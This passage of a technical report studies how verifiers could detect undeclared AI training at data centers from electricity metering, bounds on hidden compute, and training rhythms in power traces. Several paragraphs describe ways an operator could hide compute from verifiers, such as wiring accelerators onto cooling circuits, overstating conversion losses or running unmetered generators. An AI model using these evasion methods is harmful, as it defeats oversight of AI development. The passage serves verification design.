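When the generators at the reference facility are off and the batteries are full, transformers, cables and distribution units lose 2.8 MW, and the backup supply loses 2.6 MW. Both losses are at the low end of the ranges given by Mughees and colleagues. Cooling and other building loads take 7.6 MW, and the racks receive the remaining 127 MW.

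The errors in the next table are assumed, and each is one standard error. The rack meters share an error of 0.5 percent. The cooling has no meter, so the verifier estimates its electricity use from the equipment and the weather, with an error of 20 percent.

| Term | Power (MW) | Assumed error | Error (MW) | Equivalent in accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 140.0 | 0.2% | 0.28 | 200 |
| Rack inputs | 127.0 | 0.5% | 0.64 | 450 |
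| Cooling and other building loads | 7.6 | 20% | 1.52 | 1,090 |
| Conversion losses | 5.4 | 10% | 0.54 | 390 |
| Combined | | | 1.76 | 1,250 |

Cooling accounts for only about 5 percent of the power but three quarters of the squared error, much like the badly measured waste stream in Pillay's uranium plant. A better feed meter would hardly improve this balance. Metering the cooling equipment to 1 percent would halve the combined error, to 0.88 MW. This would be fairly cheap because most of the cooling load comes from a limited number of large chillers, pumps and fans.

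The balance can reveal accelerators on a cable that branches off before the rack meters, because their consumption would appear in the feed reading but in none of the declared uses. With an alarm limit of two standard errors, the verifier would investigate a gap of at least 3.5 MW (about 2,500 accelerators) if cooling is estimated, or 1.8 MW (about 1,250 accelerators) if it is metered.

An operator could try to hide such a gap by connecting the undeclared accelerators to a circuit that powers cooling equipment, so that their consumption would count as cooling. A verifier might notice that the chillers seemed to use too much power given the outdoor temperature and the heat they removed. Undeclared work on declared accelerators would not create a gap.

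An operator could also hide power use by overstating conversion losses. If both kinds of loss were at the high end of the published ranges, they would total about 9.4 MW instead of 5.4 MW. Many backup supplies have an "eco" mode that bypasses most of the conversion equipment and might cut their losses from 2 percent to 1 percent. An operator who used this mode while reporting normal losses would have 1.3 MW for undeclared use.

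Meters on both sides of the backup supply do not fully solve this problem, because the loss is a small difference between two large readings. If the readings of 131.0 and 128.4 MW have independent errors of 1 percent each, the calculated loss of 2.6 MW has an error of about 1.8 MW. Testing the equipment's efficiency directly at several load levels would give a better value for the loss.

Rack meters are needed because equipment ratings can overstate the power that servers draw. Vercellino and colleagues cite a test in which a server with Nvidia H100 chips drew at most 8.4 kW during training, 18 percent below its rating of 10.2 kW. The reference facility's 12,500 servers, with eight accelerators each, would draw about 127 MW at the rated power but only 105 MW at the measured maximum. A verifier who relied on the ratings could miss other equipment drawing 22 MW.

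### Generators and batteries

The feed meter can show a sharp drop in power while the computers continue to run. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia led many data centers to switch to their own backup systems, which cut demand on the grid by about 1.5 GW. Mughees and colleagues report a similar event in July 2026 that involved about 3.8 GW. In both cases, a verifier who looked only at the utility feeds would have missed electricity that the sites were still using.

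Data centers can also run on their own power for much longer. The AI company xAI supplemented grid power with gas turbines at its Colossus site in Tennessee before the site had a full grid connection, according to ARI's *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, an advocacy article on energy reporting. Twenty of the turbines had no permits, according to the article, and outsiders learned of their use only because civil society groups commissioned flyovers. The site draws 150 MW from the grid, slightly more than the reference facility.

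A verifier therefore has to meter every source that can supply the site. One unmetered 2.5 MW diesel generator could power almost 1,800 accelerators, and its output is nine times the error of the feed meter. Generators that are normally idle also need meters, or at least seals that show whether someone has started them.

Fuel use provides a separate check. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kWh per liter, so running the whole reference facility for ten hours would take about 350,000 liters, or around ten tanker trucks. Regular deliveries on that scale would be hard to explain as fuel for routine tests. For gas turbines, the verifier could compare the electricity output with the gas supplier's meter readings. Solar panels and fuel cells also need their own meters, and if the site sells surplus power, the feed meter must record flows in both directions.

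Batteries return energy that the site drew earlier, so their effect depends on the length of the balance period. Suppose the backup batteries can carry the racks for five minutes, which takes about 10.6 MWh. This is almost 8 percent of the energy the site uses in an hour, 0.3 percent of what it uses in a day, and about 0.01 percent in 29 days. Over a long training run, a verifier could ignore the change in storage.

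Larger batteries, which some sites install to smooth their load or store cheap power, are harder to ignore. A 400 MWh battery that goes from empty to full would change the 29-day balance by 0.4 percent. If it fully charged and discharged every day and lost 10 to 15 percent of the energy in each cycle, the losses would average around 2 MW, more than 1,000 accelerators draw. Separate meters for charging and discharging would measure this loss. Batteries inside the racks are downstream of the rack meters, so their losses count as rack consumption.

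### Shared feeds and mixed loads

Few sites are as uniform as the reference facility. A feed might also supply offices, ordinary cloud servers, a neighboring factory or several tenants. Each load adds a term to the balance, and the error in that term adds to the total error. If an ordinary computing hall on the same feed draws about 20 MW, and the verifier can only estimate this to within 10 percent, the error of 2 MW exceeds the combined error from all the other sources in the example. A separate meter on that hall, accurate to 0.5 percent, would cut the hall's error to 0.1 MW.

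Shared cooling is harder to meter because no electricity meter can show how much of a chiller's cooling goes to each building. The verifier could divide the chiller's electricity according to how much heat each building sends to it, which requires measuring water flow and temperature on each pipe. Alternatively, the verifier could draw the boundary around everything the cooling plant serves. The electricity would then not need to be divided, but the verifier would have to account for more equipment.

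Grid operators also have to define mixed loads. *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026) reports that MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, calls any load above 50 MW a large load. MISO classes such a load as computational if at least 25 MW of it comes from IT equipment, so a site could qualify even if almost half of its electricity went to something other than computing.

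### What operators already have to meter and disclose

European Union rules already require some of the figures a verifier would need. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators of data centers with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kW must report to a European database once a year. They report total energy use and the energy used by IT equipment, as well as water use, reused heat, renewable energy and data traffic. The public can see only aggregated results, and the scheme exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection.

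A verifier can learn little from annual totals. At maximum load, the reference facility's total for a full year would be about 1.2 million MWh, and a 29-day training run would make up 8 percent of it. The operator also supplies the numbers, so the report is a declaration that someone would still have to check.

In the United States, utilities and grid operators can see a site's total load, but in most places they don't know how much goes to computing and how much to cooling. ARI attributes this to the lack of standardized federal or state reporting requirements. It wants Congress to have the Energy Information Administration set up a reporting method that covers IT equipment, power sources, backup systems, cooling and other loads. These categories are nearly the same as the terms in the energy balance, although ARI's aim is better grid planning.

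Concerns about grid reliability have prompted quicker action. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued in May, urged but did not require grid companies to install fault recorders at data centers and collect information from those facilities. The information includes the split between IT and other loads at various power levels, any on-site generation, and each facility's purpose, with AI training and inference as separate categories.

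In July 2026, FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered NERC to propose enforceable standards for computational loads by the end of the year (*Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)*, 2026). NERC submitted its proposal in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

The proposed standards apply to computational loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100,000 volts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). A site with the same equipment as the reference facility could run about 35,000 accelerators without reaching 50 MW. NERC's earlier draft, which it cited in the May alert, had a 20 MW threshold and would have covered many more sites.

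*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation for ERCOT, describes what the August draft of the standards would require. Owners would have to tell grid planners how much of their load is IT equipment and what they expect to use it for, and update this at least every 13 months. Each site would also need fault recorders and disturbance recorders on all three phases of the supply. The disturbance recorders would track changes in the load over longer periods. Both types would be installed on the high-voltage side of the main transformer or at the common point of connection, so they would measure the site's total exchange with the grid but not the split between racks and cooling. The owner of the main transformer, who at some sites is also the data center's owner, would have to install and run them.

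## How far energy readings limit the amount of computation

The reference facility uses about 97,000 MWh during a 29-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This is 3.5 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per operation, counting everything the site consumes. The energy per operation varies widely, even on a single chip, so a verifier cannot reliably calculate how many operations the site has executed by dividing an energy reading by this figure.

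Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how much uncertainty this variation leaves when the power meter is perfect. They calculated a hidden-compute bound, β, which is the largest amount of undeclared computation that an energy reading cannot rule out, as a share of the machine's peak capacity. On Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, the bound was 1.16 when the verifier had only the energy reading and a confirmed number format, so the reading could not rule out undeclared work equal to the chip's entire peak capacity. Further information and assumptions lowered the bound to 0.059, but verifiers currently cannot obtain some of that information.

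### Why energy per operation has no single value

The analysis starts from a simple model of a chip's power:

P(t) = r(t) F(t) + P<sub>0</sub>(t)

P(t) is the power at time t, F(t) is the number of operations per second, and r(t) is the energy per operation. P<sub>0</sub>(t) is the overhead, the power that does not depend on the rate of computation, such as power lost to leakage current or used by idle memory and cooling. A chip that executes 100 trillion operations per second at 2 pJ each uses 200 watts for computation. With 80 watts of overhead, it draws 280 watts in total.

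The same chip would also draw 280 watts if it executed 200 trillion operations a second at 1 pJ each. A verifier who knows only the power cannot tell these cases apart. More frequent readings do not help in this model, because r and P<sub>0</sub> can both change from moment to moment.

The energy per operation depends on what happens inside the chip. Whenever a circuit switches between 0 and 1, it charges or discharges a small electrical capacitance. The power this takes is αCV<sup>2</sup>f, where C is the total capacitance of the circuits, α is the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. If the chip completes N operations per cycle, then F = Nf, and dividing the switching power by F gives:

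r = α (C/N) V<sup>2</sup>

The clock frequency cancels out, so a faster clock does not by itself increase the energy per operation. But faster clocks usually need a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage.

Kimpson and colleagues group the causes of variation into four factors:

| What varies | Why the energy changes | Range on the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers | Longer numbers need larger circuits | 13.5 times |
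| Data values | Some data make more bits switch between operations | 1.88 times |
| Location of the data | Fetching numbers from memory outside the processor takes more energy | 1.04 times |
| Supply voltage | Energy rises with the square of the voltage | About 1.5 times (assumed) |

They measured the first three factors by having an A100 multiply 2,048-by-2,048 matrices. Each multiplication takes about 17 billion operations, a number that depends only on the matrices' size. The 60 test cases combined five number formats, two data locations and six kinds of data. To isolate one factor, the researchers held the other two constant and compared the cases with the highest and lowest energy use. Over all 60 cases, energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ per operation, a factor of about 25.

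Number format makes the largest difference. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) gives typical values for 7-nanometer chips of 1.31 pJ for a 32-bit floating-point multiplication, 0.21 pJ for a 16-bit one, and 0.007 pJ for an 8-bit integer addition. These values cover only the arithmetic. A working accelerator also uses energy to move numbers and instructions.

The effect of data values on energy use is less obvious, because the chip performs the same number of operations whatever the values are. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on training language models, describes a test by Bhalachandra and colleagues in which an A100 chip multiplied two matrices of the same size, first with fixed values and then with random ones. The random values raised average power by 67 percent and slowed the chip by about 4 percent, so each operation took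 about 74 percent more energy. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) links such differences more to how much the values change from one row or column to the next than to the values themselves.

The location of the data had little effect in the A100 experiment because matrix multiplication uses each fetched number many times. Other computations reuse data much less. For H100-class chips, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) assumes 0.52 pJ per 16-bit operation and 11.68 pJ per bit moved from memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 187 pJ, about as much energy as 360 operations.

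Measurements of whole training jobs show the consequences. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) trained small language models on single chips with different batch sizes (the number of examples processed together). With one example at a time, an A100 reached 0.4 percent utilization and drew 189 watts. With 128 examples, it reached 28.1 percent and drew 307 watts. Utilization rose 70-fold while power rose by about 60 percent, so the average energy per useful operation fell by a factor of more than 40, partly because the overhead was spread over more operations.

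### Deriving the bound

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter is exact and that nobody can forge its readings. They also assume that the declared work took place, which an energy reading can't confirm.

Over a period of length T, the energy reading is a sum of three parts:

total energy = declared operations × their average cost + undeclared operations × their average cost + overhead energy

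The verifier knows the total energy and the declared number of operations, C<sub>dec</sub>, but only ranges for the other quantities. A declared operation uses between r<sub>lo</sub> and r<sub>hi</sub> of energy, an undeclared operation uses at least r<sub>cov</sub>, and the overhead energy lies within a range of width ΔE<sub>0</sub>.

An honest operator might have run declared work that cost r<sub>hi</sub> per operation while the overhead was at the top of its range. The verifier therefore has to accept any reading up to that level. But the declared work might have cost only r<sub>lo</sub> per operation, with the overhead at the bottom of its range. The difference between the two cases is energy the verifier can't assign with confidence:

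uncertain energy = (r<sub>hi</sub> − r<sub>lo</sub>) C<sub>dec</sub> + ΔE<sub>0</sub>

Dividing this by r<sub>cov</sub> gives the largest number of undeclared operations that the uncertain energy could have supplied. To express it as a share of capacity, Kimpson and colleagues divide again by C<sub>max</sub>, the number of operations the chip could execute during the period at its peak rate in the declared format. The declared utilization is h = C<sub>dec</sub>/C<sub>max</sub>. The energy limit is then:

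h (r<sub>hi</sub> − r<sub>lo</sub>)/r<sub>cov</sub> + ΔE<sub>0</sub>/(r<sub>cov</sub> C<sub>max</sub>)

Undeclared work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. The chip may be faster in another number format, so the formula includes γ, the peak rate in the format of the undeclared work divided by the peak rate in the declared format. The time limit is (1 − h)γ. Undeclared work has to satisfy both limits, so the bound is the smaller one:

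β(h) = min[ h (r<sub>hi</sub> − r<sub>lo</sub>)/r<sub>cov</sub> + ΔE<sub>0</sub>/(r<sub>cov</sub> C<sub>max</sub>), (1 − h)γ ]

The energy limit rises with h because more declared work means a larger uncertainty in its energy. The time limit falls with h because the chip has less free time. The worst case is normally where the two limits meet.

β may overstate the uncertainty because it combines the least favorable end of each range. A real chip might not be able to reach the lowest energy per unit of declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest energy per unit of undeclared work in the same run.

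### The A100 result

For their main example, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used a 16-bit format. This removes the largest source of variation from the declared work. The remaining inputs are:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| r<sub>lo</sub> to r<sub>hi</sub> | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ | Matrix multiplications in a 16-bit format |
| r<sub>cov</sub> | 0.51 pJ | Cost of additional 8-bit integer operations |
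| ΔP<sub>0</sub> | 41.2 W | Power readings in several idle states |
| Peak rate, declared format | 312 trillion operations per second | Manufacturer |
| γ | 2 | 8-bit peak of 624 trillion divided by 312 trillion |

Even when the chip was doing nothing, the overhead varied from 62.9 watts on a cold chip to 96.2 watts right after heavy work. The researchers allowed for a 5 percent measurement error at both ends, which widens the range to between 59.8 and 101.0 watts.

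To find r<sub>cov</sub>, they added increasing numbers of operations to an otherwise unchanged ten-second period. Energy rose linearly, by 0.53 pJ per additional 8-bit operation, and they used the lower confidence limit of 0.51 pJ. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given a higher figure, because it would have included a share of the overhead in the energy per operation.

The first term of the energy limit has a slope of (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 = 2.14. In the second term, the length of the period cancels out, so the overhead power can be divided by the peak rate: 41.2 W/(0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) = 0.26. The formula becomes:

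β(h) = min[ 2.14h + 0.26, 2(1 − h) ]

| Declared utilization (h) | Energy limit | Time limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case β is 1.16, at a declared utilization of 42 percent. β can exceed 1 because C<sub>max</sub> counts operations at the 16-bit rate, and the A100 is twice as fast with 8-bit integers. Unfortunately for a verifier, 42 percent is close to the utilization of an ordinary, well-run training job.

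If the verifier assumes that undeclared work also used a 16-bit format, γ is 1, r<sub>cov</sub> is 0.76 pJ, and the worst case falls to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for the training of a leading model, because they do not regard 8-bit integers as viable for it. Using the speeds the A100 reached in the tests instead of the published peak rates also lowers the bound, to 0.91.

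The researchers also checked how much of this uncertainty occurs in practice. On another A100, they compared pairs of runs that had the same declared work and nearly the same total energy but different numbers of operations. The largest difference that the energy test failed to detect was 0.41 of the chip's peak capacity, at a declared utilization of 21.6 percent, where the formula gives 0.72. The true worst case for an A100 under these conditions is therefore at least 0.41 and at most 1.16. Even the lower figure equals the chip's entire output at 41 percent utilization.

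### What further information could achieve

Better meters would not lower any of these figures, since the calculation already assumes a perfect one. The verifier has to learn more about the work or the state of the chip. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the effect of three additions, each of which builds on the previous ones:

| Condition | Input that changes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| Energy reading and confirmed 16-bit format | None | 1.16 |
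| Re-execution of the declared work under known operating conditions | r<sub>hi</sub> − r<sub>lo</sub> falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much as the AI calculations tested | r<sub>cov</sub> rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| Overhead is that of a chip in use | ΔP<sub>0</sub> falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

In re-execution, the verifier runs the declared work again on trusted hardware and measures its energy directly. This removes most of the uncertainty about data values, but the two sets of hardware may still differ in energy use. The researchers allow 0.05 pJ per operation for this gap, an assumption based partly on tests of three more A100s, whose results agreed to within 2 to 3 percent. Other chips may vary more. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), a comparison of H100 and H200 accelerators under power limits, reports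 marked differences between individual chips, although repeated results from the same chip varied by less than 5 percent. If the gap were 0.2 pJ, which Kimpson and colleagues use for hardware from different makers, the bound would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

No verifier can meet the other half of this condition today. The re-executed work has to run at the same clock speed and voltage as the original, and the verifier has to know where the chip kept its data. A power meter measures none of these. The chip could report its clock speed in a form the verifier can authenticate, the facility could lock the clock, or an antenna near the rack could pick up the clock frequency from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Kimpson and colleagues report that none of these methods is ready for use. Without one of them, the voltage could change the energy used by the declared work by a factor of about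 1.5, and the bound would remain near 1 even after re-execution.

The figures of 0.34, 0.071 and 0.059 therefore all depend on a capability that does not yet exist.

**Higher minimum energy for undeclared work.** The value of 0.51 pJ comes from multiplying matrices full of zeros, which produces nothing useful. For a more realistic value, the researchers measured part of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, while it processed real text. Most of its arithmetic used 8-bit integers. The two configurations they tested consumed 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per operation, and the lower confidence limit for the more efficient one was 2.53 pJ. Replacing 0.51 pJ with 2.53 pJ cuts the bound by almost a factor of five, the largest reduction of the three.

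The verifier knows nothing about the undeclared work, so this step holds only if that work resembles the two configurations or the verifier has other grounds for believing that it uses at least as much energy per unit of computation. Kimpson and colleagues do not present 2.53 pJ as a minimum for all useful computation.

A chip that computes throughout the period can't have an overhead as low as that of a cold, unused chip, so the cold states can be left out, which raises the bottom of the overhead range to 69.7 watts. The overhead still accounts for about 70 percent of the final bound of 0.059. A trusted on-site instrument that measured the overhead directly would lower the bound to about 0.030.

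### A year at the reference facility

The reference facility could execute about 3.15 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year at its peak rate. Multiplying this by the A100 bounds only illustrates what the percentages could mean for a large site, because the bounds apply to a single device. Kimpson and colleagues have not extended them to whole facilities, where many chips share power supply and cooling and the declared work may be spread unevenly among them.

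| Worst-case β | Operations not excluded in a year | Number of accelerators at which 10<sup>26</sup> operations a year remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 3.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2,700 |
| 0.34 | 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 9,300 |
| 0.071 | 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 45,000 |
| 0.059 | 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 54,000 |

Even the lowest bound would allow a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold for AI models under a 2023 United States executive order that is no longer in force. With β at 0.059, energy readings could rule out a run of that size over a year only if the site had no more than about 54,000 accelerators like those at the reference facility.

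The worst case for the lowest bound occurs at a declared utilization of 97 percent, which real training does not reach. At 40 percent, the same formula gives 0.048, or 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations a year, which is still above the threshold.

Shorter accounting periods would not solve the problem. Each monthly balance would have an uncertainty of about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well below 10<sup>26</sup>, but a training run can continue from one month to the next. The uncertainty doesn't average out over the year, because it comes from unknown features of the work rather than random meter noise. It resembles the shared error in Pillay's uranium plant, which grows in proportion to the amount measured.

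### The same problem in large nuclear plants

Nuclear accounting becomes less sensitive in absolute terms as plants get bigger. The IAEA expects a standard error of 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing. For a hypothetical plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, this is an uncertainty of 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity of 8 kg.

Whatever the plant's size, IAEA inspectors aim to be able to conclude that nobody diverted one significant quantity or more during the balance period. If the standard error is 1 percent of annual throughput, it reaches 8 kg in a plant that handles 800 kg a year. With an alarm limit of two standard errors, a loss from the 8-tonne plant would have to reach about 290 kg to have a 95 percent chance of detection.

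The reference facility has the same problem with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A small percentage of a very large flow can exceed a fixed limit, so a percentage acceptable at a small site may be too high at a large one.

However, the 1 percent for plutonium is a standard error, which lets a verifier calculate the probability of detecting a loss of any given size, while β is a worst case with no probability attached. The threshold for plutonium, a significant quantity, is based on how much material a weapon requires, including manufacturing losses, while the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a regulatory choice that governments can change.

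### Limits of the A100 measurements

All the measured values come from one model of accelerator in one computer cluster. The formula is general, but its inputs would have to be measured again for each new chip, and the resulting bound could be higher or lower. For example, a chip that handles very short number formats much faster than 16-bit numbers would have a higher γ, and its lowest-energy operations might use less than 0.51 pJ. Both would raise the bound.

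Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from a counter on the chip rather than an external meter. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100, so the researchers adopted a 5 percent tolerance that the company gives for power readings on much older chips.

An external meter would be harder for the operator to manipulate, but it would also measure other equipment. At the reference facility, the other server components draw about 570 watts per accelerator, including conversion losses. If the verifier knew this figure only to within 10 percent, the uncertainty would be 57 watts in either direction, more than the whole overhead range of the A100. Cooling would add further uncertainty to a reading at the feed.

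The cluster also did not let the researchers control the clock speed, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz in the main experiment, or within about 3 percent of the midpoint. The factor of 1.5 for voltage is therefore an estimate from general knowledge of chips. Over the full range of clock speeds, the energy per declared operation would probably vary more widely than 1.10 to 2.19 pJ, and the undeclared operations that use the least energy might use even less. The bound of 1.16 could then be too low.

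The analysis may understate what a verifier can learn from power because it uses only the total energy. Real chips can raise or lower their power only so quickly, and these limits, combined with a declared schedule, might exclude some of the possibilities that the total leaves open. The shape of the power trace also contains clues about the kind of work.

### Estimates when the operator cooperates

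Energy readings are more informative if the operator truthfully describes the work and the verifier only has to check whether the reading fits that description. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, tested this approach on servers with eight H100 accelerators each. They used power readings from nine training jobs, which ran on one to 64 servers. For each job, they calculated the number of operations per training step from the model's type and size, the batch size and other settings. They then fitted a curve that predicts a server's average power from this number.

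The predictions of total energy were off by about 11 percent on average for the jobs used to fit the curve, and by 5.4 percent for four other jobs. Estimates based on the rated power of the chips were off by 27 percent, and those based on the rated power of the whole servers by 37 percent. One reason is that the servers never averaged more than 76 percent of their 10.2 kW rating. They also drew about 1.8 kW when idle, so a substantial part of the reading did not come from computation.

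An error of 5.4 percent in the 127 MW that reaches the reference facility's racks is still 6.9 MW, enough to power about 5,400 accelerators with their share of the servers. The assumed error of the rack meters is only 0.64 MW, so even with full cooperation, the prediction is much less certain than the measurement.

More detail about the work can reduce the error further. Enskat and Wiesner ran almost 3,000 training tests on six models of graphics processor, including the A100 but not the H100. When they fitted a single line for each processor to predict power from utilization, the error was around 10 percent. It fell to around 1 percent, close to the variation between repeated runs of the same job, when they fitted a separate line for each combination of number format and batch size. However, they calculated this error on the data they had used for the fit, so predictions for new jobs might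 be less accurate.

Both studies predict power or energy from known work. A verifier who instead estimates operations from power will get a larger percentage error. On the A100, Enskat and Wiesner found that power rose by about 4.5 watts for each percentage point of utilization. At 307 watts and 28 percent utilization, a power error of 1 percent is about 3 watts, or 0.7 percentage points of utilization, which changes the estimated number of operations by about 2.4 percent. A power error of 11 percent, the average for the A100 when the format and batch size are unknown, changes the estimate by more than a quarter.

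How a job is distributed across servers can also change the relationship between power and computation. Newkirk and colleagues include two runs of the same language model, one on eight servers and one on 64, with the same calculated number of operations per server in each step. The servers averaged 7.73 kW in the first run and 5.91 kW in the second. The second run lasted only about two minutes, so starting and stopping may explain part of the difference. Someone relying on power alone might still have concluded that each server in the larger run did much less work per step.

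A cooperative operator could reduce such errors by letting the verifier measure known jobs on the installed hardware. Enskat and Wiesner found that each processor model needs its own calibration, which a single series of tests can provide for training on one chip. A facility would need additional tests with many accelerators working together, because communication and waiting times also affect power. If the operator later changed the number format or the batch size, the verifier would have to know in order to choose the right calibration.

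## Detecting training from a facility's power trace

Second-to-second changes in a site's power draw might show whether it trained a model or answered customers' questions, which a total in megawatt-hours can't show. When thousands of accelerators train one model, they compute at the same time and then exchange results at the same time, so the site's power rises and falls with each step, often about once a second. A verifier could look for this pattern at a site whose operator has declared only inference.

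The detection rates published so far for such a test come from simulated power traces. Nobody has yet published a trial of it at a working data center.

### Why training has a rhythm and inference usually does not

In each training step, the accelerators draw close to full power while they do dense arithmetic and less while they exchange results. None can begin the next step until the slowest has finished.

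Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled this cycle to find out whether AI data centers could set off oscillations in the power grid. In their model, step number i lasts:

T<sub>i</sub> = 1 / [f<sub>0</sub>(1 + ξ<sub>i</sub>)]

Here f<sub>0</sub> is the frequency of the rhythm, between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), and ξ<sub>i</sub> is a random variation of about 10 percent from one step to the next. The compute phase takes 55 to 80 percent of each step, and power drops by about 30 percent in the communication phase. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model using a smaller dataset, has a slower rhythm of 0.3 to 0.7 Hz and deeper drops of about 80 percent.

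The accelerator chips at the reference facility draw 70 MW at full load. A 30 percent drop would be 21 MW at the chips, or about 23 MW at the feed if a tenth of the power is lost on the way. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates a much larger swing of 67 MW for 100,000 chips of the same type, because it assumes that each chip falls from 700 watts to about 100 watts when idle. The actual drop depends partly on the software, and is smaller if the accelerators can keep calculating while data travels between them.

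Inference draws power less regularly because requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths. The serving software adds and removes requests at every step, and separate groups of accelerators don't wait for one another, so their fluctuations partly cancel. If the power of each of the reference facility's 12,500 servers varied independently by 1 kW, the total would typically vary by √12,500 × 1 kW, or about 0.11 MW, compared with 12.5 MW if all the servers varied in step.

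### Measured traces

Measurements on groups of accelerators partly support this account. Vercellino and colleagues recorded power every 0.1 seconds while up to 64 H100 accelerators fine-tuned a language model. Step-to-step fluctuations became more pronounced as the researchers added servers. The standard deviation of the power rose in proportion to the number of servers, whereas it would have risen only with the square root of that number if the servers had fluctuated independently. However, the standard deviation also includes the slow rise in power at the start of each run.

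The same researchers trained an image model on 64 accelerators, and power draw varied between about 12 and 48 kW. The software caused much of this variation by generating test images between periods of training, so the 36 kW range does not show how large the one-second swings were.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports power traces from 1,788 fine-tuning runs, most of them on four accelerators. Power followed a pattern that repeated with each training step, with a longer dip whenever the system saved a copy of the model. The collection does not yet include runs spanning several servers or readings from a whole facility.

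The best full-scale evidence comes from Meta. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 accelerators. It reports that when most of a cluster works on one training run, the dips in power at individual accelerators add up to large swings for the whole data center. Meta developed software to suppress these swings because it considered them a risk to the grid and its own equipment.

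### How the detector follows the rhythm

A steady rhythm appears in a frequency spectrum as a narrow peak, called a line. A line is easy to find if its frequency stays constant, but the frequency of a real training run drifts. One overheated chip or congested network link slows every accelerator in the run, sometimes for seconds, sometimes for hours. Over a long recording, the line spreads across many frequencies and no longer stands out.

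Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a detector that follows the line as it moves. It uses the Viterbi algorithm, which researchers also use to track faint signals in sonar recordings and gravitational-wave data. The detector works in five steps:

1. It cuts a 300-second trace into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each of which overlaps the next by half.
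2. It computes the spectrum of each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 0.0625 Hz apart, which gives 23 narrow frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. It divides the strength of each bin by the median of its frame and takes the natural logarithm. Slow changes in the site's total power therefore don't look like a line.
4. It searches for the path through the frames, one bin per frame, that stays on the strongest bins without moving too much.
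5. It reports training if the score of the best path exceeds a threshold.

The score is:

V = (1/N) × max [ΣL − λ × Σ|change in bin number|]

N is the number of frames, L is the logarithm from the third step for each bin on the path, and λ is the penalty for moving by one bin, which the researchers set to 1. Suppose a line is eight times as strong as the median in all 36 frames, so L is ln 8, or 2.08. If the line moves by one bin ten times, the score is 2.08 − 10/36 = 1.80.

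Even a trace that contains only noise has a best path. In one simulated inference trace, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91. Noise may be strong in one bin for a frame or two, but a path that moves slowly cannot stay on the strongest bins for five minutes.

There are 23<sup>36</sup> possible paths, far too many to check individually. For each bin in a frame, the algorithm keeps only the best path that ends there, then tries extending these 23 paths to each bin of the next frame. This takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons for the whole trace.

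### Results on simulated traces

Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 traces with a large training run and 200 in which inference took its place. Both sets also contained four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which together accounted for a tenth of peak power. The researchers set the threshold so that 1 percent of the traces without the large run caused a false alarm.

When the operator made no attempt to hide the run, the detector found all the training traces if the rhythm typically drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, 99 percent at 0.8 Hz and 96 percent at 1.5 Hz. A test that looks for a peak at a fixed frequency found 98 percent without drift, but only 59 percent with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23 percent with 0.4 Hz. A second fixed-frequency test never found more than 3 percent, because ordinary variation between steps made the spectral line too wide for it even without drift.

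With 200 traces per set, the false-alarm rate is uncertain. Two false alarms in 200 traces are compatible with a true rate of about 0.3 to 3.6 percent. Even 1 percent would be too high for continuous monitoring, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods and a compliant site would set off almost three false alarms a day.

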